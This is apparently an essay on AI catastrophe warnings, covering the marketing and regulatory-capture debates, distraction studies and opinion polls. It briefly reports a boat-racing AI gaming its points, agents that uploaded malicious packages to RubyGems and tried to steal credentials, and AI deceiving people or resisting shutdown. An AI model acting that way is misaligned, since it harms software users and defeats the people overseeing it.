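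Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives an example from before chatbots. In 2019 many people were blaming Brexit and Donald Trump's election on Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had used Facebook data in political campaigns. Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch", because if Facebook ads could change how people voted, they could surely change which shoes people bought. In 2023 the journalist Brian Merchant made the same argument about OpenAI, saying it didn't need to worry about scaring customers away because fearsome power was what it was selling. Vinsel was a guest on a Vice podcast about AI doom, whose introduction joked that people who say a technology could ruin us all are selling something.

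In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna call the people who fear AI and the people who promote it "two sides of the same coin" (quoted in Bender and colleagues' reading list). They argue that both groups believe AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will be beneficial "if we play our cards right". This description is close to the position of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI could do great good or great harm, and that the size of the risk depends heavily on the people who build and govern it. But the description doesn't fit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to halt AI development, so they can't think it inevitable, and they expect it to end in human extinction if nobody halts it.

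A warning is "criti-hype" only if the company claims it relies on are hype. Anyone who uses the term is therefore assuming that the warning exaggerates what AI can do, and still has to show that it does.

Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that researchers ascribe goals to it only because this helps them predict its outputs. He says people who warn of catastrophe then treat these ascribed goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. He is right that an ascribed goal is different from a real cause, but the warning requires only that a system behave as if it had goals, which it can do whether or not those goals are real causes. Seymour also says that any goals a model did have would be human purposes reflected in its design. A small counterexample is the AI system that, in a boat-racing game, circled to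 collect points instead of finishing the race as its designers intended.

### Do warnings help to sell AI?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, "intentional or not". He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He also suggests that an AI able to wipe out civilisation would be able to handle routine work such as emails.

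Seymour doesn't doubt Coxon's sincerity either, or Evan Hubinger's. Both critics are concerned with the effects of warnings, so pointing out that the people giving them are sincere doesn't answer the criticism.

Timnit Gebru focuses more on motives. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing faulty and unreliable systems. On Duran's podcast a month later, she said the warnings carried a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if you don't let them. She linked the recent increase in such talk to defence contracts and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share offerings.

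She then added that the companies were using the same talk as an excuse not to offer shares. That makes her explanation very hard to test, since it fits whatever the companies do. (Anthropic went public two weeks later, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.)

The argument that catastrophe warnings are advertising is more plausible when the danger comes from an ability customers want. Newport thinks the AI companies sound absurd, and in *Dear AI Companies* he compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. But a truck that might catch fire is no better at pulling a trailer, so the warning wouldn't help Ford sell it. An AI agent that can break into a company's computers is probably also good at programming, which customers pay for.

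Still, companies don't behave as if fear were good for business. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The ones he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. Futrelle recounts that OpenAI insisted its agents' actions were "benign" after researchers discovered that they had got into RubyGems, a store of code that programmers use across the software industry. The researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials.

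Companies in other industries have usually played down danger too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives tobacco and energy as examples. It also mentions a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks.

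Swoboda and his colleagues also looked at investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing. They found no evidence that the talk caused the funding, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT caused both. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the group has a stake in the question. Their explanation is still the more plausible one, because investors could see that millions of people were using ChatGPT.

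The critics do have one good historical case, in which a warning helped to create an AI company. Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, when Google had recently bought OpenAI's rival DeepMind. But the warning worked differently from an advertisement, by persuading wealthy people that they ought to build AI themselves before someone worse did.

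### Does it matter who gives the warning?

A speaker's interest can help us judge how much weight to give their word, but not whether what they say is true. Sunscreen companies, for example, profit when people worry about skin cancer, and the sun does cause skin cancer.

Suppose an AI executive has a 90% chance of warning of catastrophe whether or not the danger is real. Hearing the warning then shouldn't change your opinion of the danger in either direction, though people sometimes treat the marketing value of such warnings as a reason to think AI is safe. To judge the danger, you would need other evidence, such as what the systems have done in tests.

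Many people who give the warning have less to gain from it than an executive does. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Academics and politicians signed the extinction statement, as well as executives. Within days of Coxon's resignation, two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, announced that they were leaving for METR, an AI safety organisation.

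Some critics of catastrophe warnings also have commercial interests in AI. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and was sceptical about futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to the focus on extinction at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. If we dismissed every claim that suited an AI company, we would have to dismiss the distraction argument too.

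Some people on the political left now see the warning as a way to fight the industry. Futrelle's advice in *The Nation* was to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Eight days before it published Seymour's article, *Jacobin* published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which calls the risks existential and says that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Merchant, who called the fear marketing in 2023, still doesn't believe the warning but thinks it may help the movement against big tech (*The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, 2026).

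### Who would gain from the rules?

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 have revived the complaint of regulatory capture, in which companies get regulation that suits them at the public's expense. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing from the companies that build the most advanced models, place evaluators inside those companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

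David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December. Gebru had used the same phrase about the industry in October, from a very different political position. The Patriot Post, a conservative site, asked in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) who stood to benefit most from the plan.

The phrase covers two opposite worries. One is that the rules will be too burdensome for small companies. Suppose that testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend all of it. If the rules apply only to companies training the most advanced models, most start-ups would be exempt, so the burden on start-ups depends largely on where lawmakers set the threshold.

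The other worry is that the rules will be too weak because the industry has designed them. Gebru said the companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to an essay that Amodei had published in September. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and telling people about a potential $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was very worried, but not worried enough to delay the share offering. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf answered that bank supervisors get results only because the government can impose serious penalties.

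Noah (2026) similarly argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the government should regulate AI but shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The November plan addresses part of this objection, since a government that can block a training run has real power over a company. It doesn't address Karpf's more general objection to letting the industry decide how to restrain itself.

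Nobody can measure who would gain from the plan, because it isn't law yet. The clearest earlier case is evidence against regulatory capture. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies.

### Do warnings make people worry less about present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their editorial. The editors assumed that people who hear about doomsday pay less attention to today's risks. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that assumption on the public.

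*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

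Each participant was in one of four groups. The first read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. The second read five about AI's immediate harms, and the third read five about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

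Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes, present harms and benefits. This question turned out to mix likelihood with severity, so in the later experiments Hoes and Gilardi also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the average effect of reading the catastrophe headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P value after correction |
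|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
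| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would pass by luck.

As expected, the headlines raised people's fear of catastrophe. The effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point on a five-point scale, which is modest, but they had read only five headlines. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, the effects on concern about those harms would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is clearly larger than chance would produce.

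The exception is the fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought present harms would be. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction, and it is the study's best evidence for distraction. It didn't recur in June, when the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, judging by the measured effect and its uncorrected P value of 0.45. A fall as large as May's is therefore unlikely in that experiment. But the June experiment had no British participants, and it asked everyone to rate every statement instead of one from each category, so the effect could still be real but limited to Britain or to the question format used in May.

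In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained people's top concerns even after they had read about extinction. Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

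Ratings may also miss distraction, because a person can give two dangers eight out of ten each, while a newspaper can't lead its front page with both. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the dangers, which forces a choice. But all the answers came from people who had just read a few headlines in a survey in the first half of 2024, so they don't show how someone would respond after reading such headlines every week for three years.

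These experiments also come closest to testing the advertising argument, because they show that warnings make people think AI is more capable of causing catastrophe, though that isn't the same as thinking it more useful. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI's capability to bring benefits and, in May, about its perceived power. Their short article discusses neither result, but they have published their data, so someone could check. Nobody seems to have run the more direct test of describing the same AI product to two groups, warning one about catastrophe, and asking both what they would pay.

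### Funding, news coverage and lawmakers' time

A government could neglect present harms even if the public worried about them as much as ever. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the simple claim that catastrophe warnings distract individuals, but says the results leave open who sets the agenda and where funding and regulators' attention go. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

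The limited evidence comes mostly from what governments and funders did after the warnings became prominent in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content around the time he vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues add that online searches about AI ethics rose or held steady, and that organisations working on present harms continued to attract funding. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave Gebru's institute a two-year, $1.1 million grant in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. Foundations can take a long time to decide on grants, though, so this one may be weak evidence of the statement's effect.

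The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this was natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. Their defence of the agenda is reasonable, but in making it they concede that present harms got less of the summit's time.

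None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in all aspects of AI rose sharply after ChatGPT. If news coverage of AI tripled while coverage of its present harms only doubled, present harms would be getting more attention than before but a smaller share of the total. To isolate the effect of the warnings, researchers would need to track coverage, hearings or grants before and after particular warnings, and compare the changes with those for a topic that the warnings didn't affect.

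Swoboda and colleagues accept that there can be trade-offs between addressing the two kinds of risk. Someone worried about present harms might tell a developer to start by removing bias and toxic language from its training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would do nothing to prevent it. A developer with limited staff would have to choose which risk to work on.

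## What does the public believe about what AI is and how dangerous it is?

In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Three months earlier, hardly any voters had named AI as one of their most important issues. People can quote one result or the other to argue that the public is terrified or indifferent, so the exact wording of the questions matters.

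### What Americans said in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Public First, a London polling company, had put a different question to 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September. Of those who answered, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The 17% is hard to interpret, because someone can be almost certain that AI will be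 able to destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Hearing that AI has no goals of its own should do little to reassure the larger group. But respondents had to choose one, and many probably fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

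Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Yet in the *Politico* poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of catastrophe believe the warning, while 26% thought it was marketing, as some critics say. These findings are compatible, because an executive who sincerely believes that his product might kill everyone and keeps building it gives people a good reason not to trust him.

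Slowing AI development has broad public support. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

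The share of people who want to stop AI development altogether depends on the alternatives a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred a slowdown. The *Politico* poll asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Some of them would probably have chosen a slowdown if Public First had offered one. People can also want a pause without rejecting AI. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), almost half of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

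### How the wording changes the answer

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The same month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction and which of several threats was most likely to cause it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey by the magazine *The Argument* that asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction and their political priorities.

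| Date | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern about AI ending the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| April 2023 | Likelihood of AI causing extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| April 2023 | Likelihood of AI causing extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| April 2023 | Most likely cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war |
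| May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| May–June 2026 | Two most important issues | 6% included AI |
| September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The first four results come from the same country in the same month, so events can't explain the gap between 46% and 4%, which comes mostly from differences between the questions.

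Asking people whether they are "concerned" mixes up how likely they think something is with how bad they think it would be. Two people might both put the chance of extinction at 1%, but one says she is very concerned because a 1% chance of everyone dying is appalling, while the other says he isn't concerned because 1% is small. They agree about AI and differ only in how they read the question. Asking whether extinction is "likely" gets closer to what people expect, though some people call a one-in-five chance likely and others use the word only for better than even. Asking for a percentage avoids that problem, but people who have no idea often say 50%.

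Ranking measures how a worry compares with other worries. In *The Argument*'s survey, a quarter of voters thought that AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't put it among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and did. Jain's headline describes the quarter as people who "don't care", which I think goes too far. A voter might be frightened of AI and still choose prices and healthcare as her top two issues, because they affect her now and she thinks politicians can do something about them. Jain gives a gentler explanation, that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, brought up the *Terminator* films and then said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

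Some questions also push people towards an answer. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. It found that 63% said yes, but people can agree that something *could* happen while thinking it unlikely. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 voters by YouGov and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 76% were worried that machines would pose a threat to humanity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development*. That is 30 points more than YouGov had found in April with its own question. However, the poll covered voters rather than all adults, and "a threat to humanity"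 can mean many things besides extinction.

### Has fear of extinction grown since 2023?

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could cause human extinction, so its polls are the best guide to the trend in the United States. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36%, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Concern therefore fell for a year and a half, then returned to roughly its earlier level.

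The extinction statement of May 2023 came out between the first two of those polls, and concern did not rise. Concern might have fallen further without the statement, but this is some evidence against the view that a prominent warning must frighten the public for good.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while it barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI and had the chance to hear the same warnings. But President Trump has dismissed those warnings, and people often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust.

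A survey in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found a similar pattern. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, though the overall figure hardly moved. Even so, majorities of both candidates' voters in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI, with 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saying so.

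There is little evidence that the warnings of September 2026 changed people's minds. The share of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39% in a month, but a three-point gap can easily arise by chance in samples of this size. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but it had already found 55% in March, up from 44% a year earlier, so that rise came before the warnings.

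Comparing different pollsters is riskier. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said too quickly. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. Opinion appears steady if Pew's undecided respondents are included and softer if they are excluded, so it would be unwise to conclude either. Comparable long-run surveys about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*

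### Outside the United States

In Britain, the 2023 warnings seem to have registered. YouGov had been asking Britons about threats to human survival for six years when *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) recorded a sudden ten-point jump in the share who counted AI among the top threats. The extinction statement and ChatGPT were both in the news at the time.

During the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 50% of Britons thought first of everyday matters such as jobs when AI came up, while 18% thought first of humanity's survival. These figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked, despite months of apocalyptic front pages. In September 2026, after another week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that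 worry was rising again.

Americans are unusually uneasy about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. The question measured general mood, so a South Korean who is relaxed about AI in daily life may still worry about extinction.

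### What do people think AI is?

Pollsters sometimes tell people what AI is before asking about it. The Quinnipiac University Poll has described it as technology that lets computers do things humans typically do, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". People who believe AI only predicts words and people who believe it thinks could both accept this description, because it covers what AI does but not how it works.

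In 2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale from 1 to 100. *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024) reports that about two-thirds chose a rating above 1, and that people who used ChatGPT more tended to give higher ratings.

The two-thirds figure doesn't show that most people think ChatGPT is conscious, since it would include someone who picked 4 out of 100. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The public's median estimate of the chance that any AI system already had experiences was 5%, meaning that at least half of people said 5% or less. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures. The researchers' median was 1%. In 2023, the Sentience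 Institute asked more simply whether any existing AI was sentient, and about one American in five said yes. Depending on the question, the result can be two-thirds, a fifth or 5%, though the underlying opinions may be much the same.

In 2024, most Americans agreed that AI had no subjective experience, but they were far less sure that this would stay true. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would have subjective experience rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100.

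Dreksler and colleagues also asked which jobs an AI could do as well as a person without having experiences. Most of the public thought that an AI would need experiences to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most of the researchers did not think so for any ability on the list. This could matter a good deal to people who explain AI, because a listener who believes that judging a case takes feelings will hear "it feels nothing" and wrongly conclude that no AI will ever make a competent judge.

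The public also seems less aware of what AI already does. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. On two questions about what AI can do, rather than whether it has experiences, just under half could correctly say whether AI can deceive people, and even fewer knew whether it can act to stop people from shutting it down.

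Metaphors give a less precise picture of what people believe, but people choose them freely. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and her colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over twelve months and sorted them into 20 main types. They used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI sound. Over the year, human-likeness scores rose by 34% and warmth scores by 41%. The metaphors and scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Americans were therefore moving from the idea of AI as a tool towards friendlier and more human images while educators were asking teachers to avoid human-like language. The study was about trust and willingness to use AI, though, and people who think of AI as a warm helper may be no more afraid of extinction than people who think of it as a tool.

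### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent years studying why people fear some hazards far more than the death toll seems to justify. In the research he described in *Perception of Risk* (1987), people rated dozens of hazards on a series of scales. Do those at risk choose to take it? Can they control it? Could it kill many people at once? Do scientists understand it? Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so Slovic and his colleagues could use a statistical method called factor analysis to boil them down to two scores:

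- **Dread** is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and potentially catastrophic, especially if they threaten future generations.
- **Unknown risk** is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science.

Handguns scored high on dread but were well understood, and microwave ovens were the reverse. Nuclear power scored high on dread and was also poorly understood. Two groups of laypeople, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings tracked annual deaths from each hazard, while the laypeople's tracked mainly dread.

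Extinction by AI closely fits Slovic's list. It would be fatal, worldwide and involuntary, and it would leave no future generations. Nobody has observed it, and specialists disagree about how likely it is. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, which is what you would expect if dread lies behind people's concern. Slovic also argued that an accident can cause alarm out of proportion to its damage if people take it as a sign of worse to come, which may help explain the mood after the summer's break-in at Hugging Face.

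The experts Slovic compared with the public could use annual deaths to judge risk. Experts on AI have no such figure to correct the public with, because nobody can count the deaths from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. So although some people thought the public was irrational about nuclear power, Slovic's work doesn't show that it is irrational about AI.

Telling people how a language model predicts the next token might make AI seem less mysterious, which should lower its score for unknown risk, the first of his two measures. But it wouldn't give them more control over AI, so it probably wouldn't lower the score for dread, which had more influence on how risky people thought a hazard was. A full explanation could even make AI seem more unknown, since it would have to mention that nobody wrote the rules the system follows.

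On some questions, people who use AI are less worried about it than people who don't, as you would expect if unfamiliarity drives fear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 69% of heavy users expected it to harm privacy, about the same as the 68% of non-users who did.

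By contrast, concern about extinction was higher among people who used AI more, at least in the early days of ChatGPT. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the users weren't simply more anxious in general. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents, according to MarketingProfs.

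This casts doubt on the idea that fear of catastrophe is just fear of something unfamiliar and will fade once people have tried the technology. It doesn't refute Slovic, though. His "unknown" score describes a hazard, and you can use a chatbot every day without anyone understanding how a future superintelligence would behave. He was also comparing hazards with each other, and the fact that more dreaded hazards seem riskier doesn't explain why one person worries about AI more than her neighbour.

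### Do people who see AI as a mindless tool worry less?

A rough calculation shows that many Americans think AI probably feels nothing and still worry about it. In 2024, at least half of the public put the chance that AI has experiences at 5% or less. In September 2026, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival. If the 2024 figure still holds, the two groups add up to at least 123% of the population, so at least 23% of Americans must belong to both, and the overlap could be much larger.

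That leaves open whether they worry less than people who think AI has a mind. They might, judging by a survey in which Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them. Of the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed, compared with 46% and 25% of AI researchers. So many people think a mind makes a machine more dangerous, and telling them that AI has no mind might well reassure them. But respondents were comparing two hypothetical kinds of AI, not reporting how much they fear the AI that exists.

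The Future of Life Institute found that people who scored high on its knowledge questions about AI were more likely to regard the risks as good reasons not to develop expert-level and superhuman systems. This is close to what we want to know, but the questions were about what AI can do, not whether it has a mind. Some of the facts were also alarming in themselves, such as AI's ability to deceive people, so we would expect the people who knew them to be more alarmed.

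Suppose a pollster asked people both what AI is and how dangerous it is, and found that those who call it a mindless tool worry less. This wouldn't show that being told AI is a mindless tool had calmed them, because how much people use AI could explain the whole difference. Heavier users of ChatGPT rated its capacity for experience higher, and in 2023 frequent users of AI were also more worried about extinction.

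In a hypothetical group of 100 frequent users and 100 people who never use AI, 60% of the users and 40% of the non-users are worried, whether or not they think AI has something like a mind. Seventy of the users and 30 of the non-users think it does. Of these 100 believers, 54 are worried (42 users and 12 non-users), compared with 46 of the 100 disbelievers (18 users and 28 non-users). The believers' rate of worry is eight points higher, even though believing that AI has a mind has no effect on worry in this example.

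A pollster could address this by comparing frequent users only with other frequent users, but age, politics and a taste for science fiction might cause the same problem, and no survey measures every such factor. Fear of AI could also influence what people believe it is. Someone who has become frightened of AI may start to describe it as scheming, or may grow tired of being frightened and look for an article that calls it autocomplete. People who think of AI as a tool may also have reached that view by using a chatbot to write emails, without ever coming across the deflationary message.

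Interviewing the same people again would help a little, because it would show whether their view of AI changes before or after their level of worry does. Annenberg already does this. Its summer survey included 1,241 people who had also answered in the spring, so it would only have to add a question about AI minds and another about catastrophe. To measure the message's effect, researchers have to decide at random who hears it.

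## Does giving people more facts bring them closer to the experts?

Scientists have often assumed that people who object to nuclear power or genetically modified (GM) food would object less if they knew more science. Critics call this the *deficit model*, which holds that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge, and that supplying the knowledge will fix this. Either claim can be wrong even if the other is right. People who disagree out of ignorance may ignore a lecture from someone they distrust, and people who disagree because they want different things may still change their minds when they learn something new.

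### From explaining to listening

The Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), written by a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, made explaining science a public cause in Britain. The group argued that hostility or indifference to science was weakening British industry, and that better understanding would make the country richer and its decisions wiser. They said scientists had a duty to communicate with the public, and called for science lessons for every pupil up to 16, more science in the newspapers, and training for scientists in dealing with journalists. Nearly all of this would move information in one direction, from scientists to everyone else.

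People often, and a little unfairly, treat the Bodmer report as the deficit model's founding text. The group hoped that knowing some basic science would make the world seem "less threatening", but they also wrote that wider understanding would not automatically produce a consensus on issues such as acid rain or nuclear power. They wanted people to decide on better grounds, whatever they decided, and someone can do that and still disagree with the experts.

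In 1985 hardly anyone had measured what adults knew about science, rather than how they felt about it. Three years later Jon Miller in the United States and John Durant's team in Britain developed a factual quiz that researchers still use, with questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria and whether all radioactivity is man-made. Many people did badly. Their low scores seemed to explain why the public was suspicious of new technology, and teaching people more facts seemed the obvious remedy.

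Confidence in that remedy fell in the 1990s. British ministers had repeatedly assured people that beef was safe to eat, but in 1996 they had to admit that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans. In 2000 a House of Lords committee described a "crisis of trust" and called on researchers to engage in dialogue, according to Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report*. One of the committee's members told the House of Lords in 2001 that scientists had to listen to the public as well as inform it. According to Times Higher Education's *Fill the knowledge gap and rebuild trust in science* (2000), the deficit model had given way to one in which scientists have as much to learn as to teach.

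### What the sheep farmers knew

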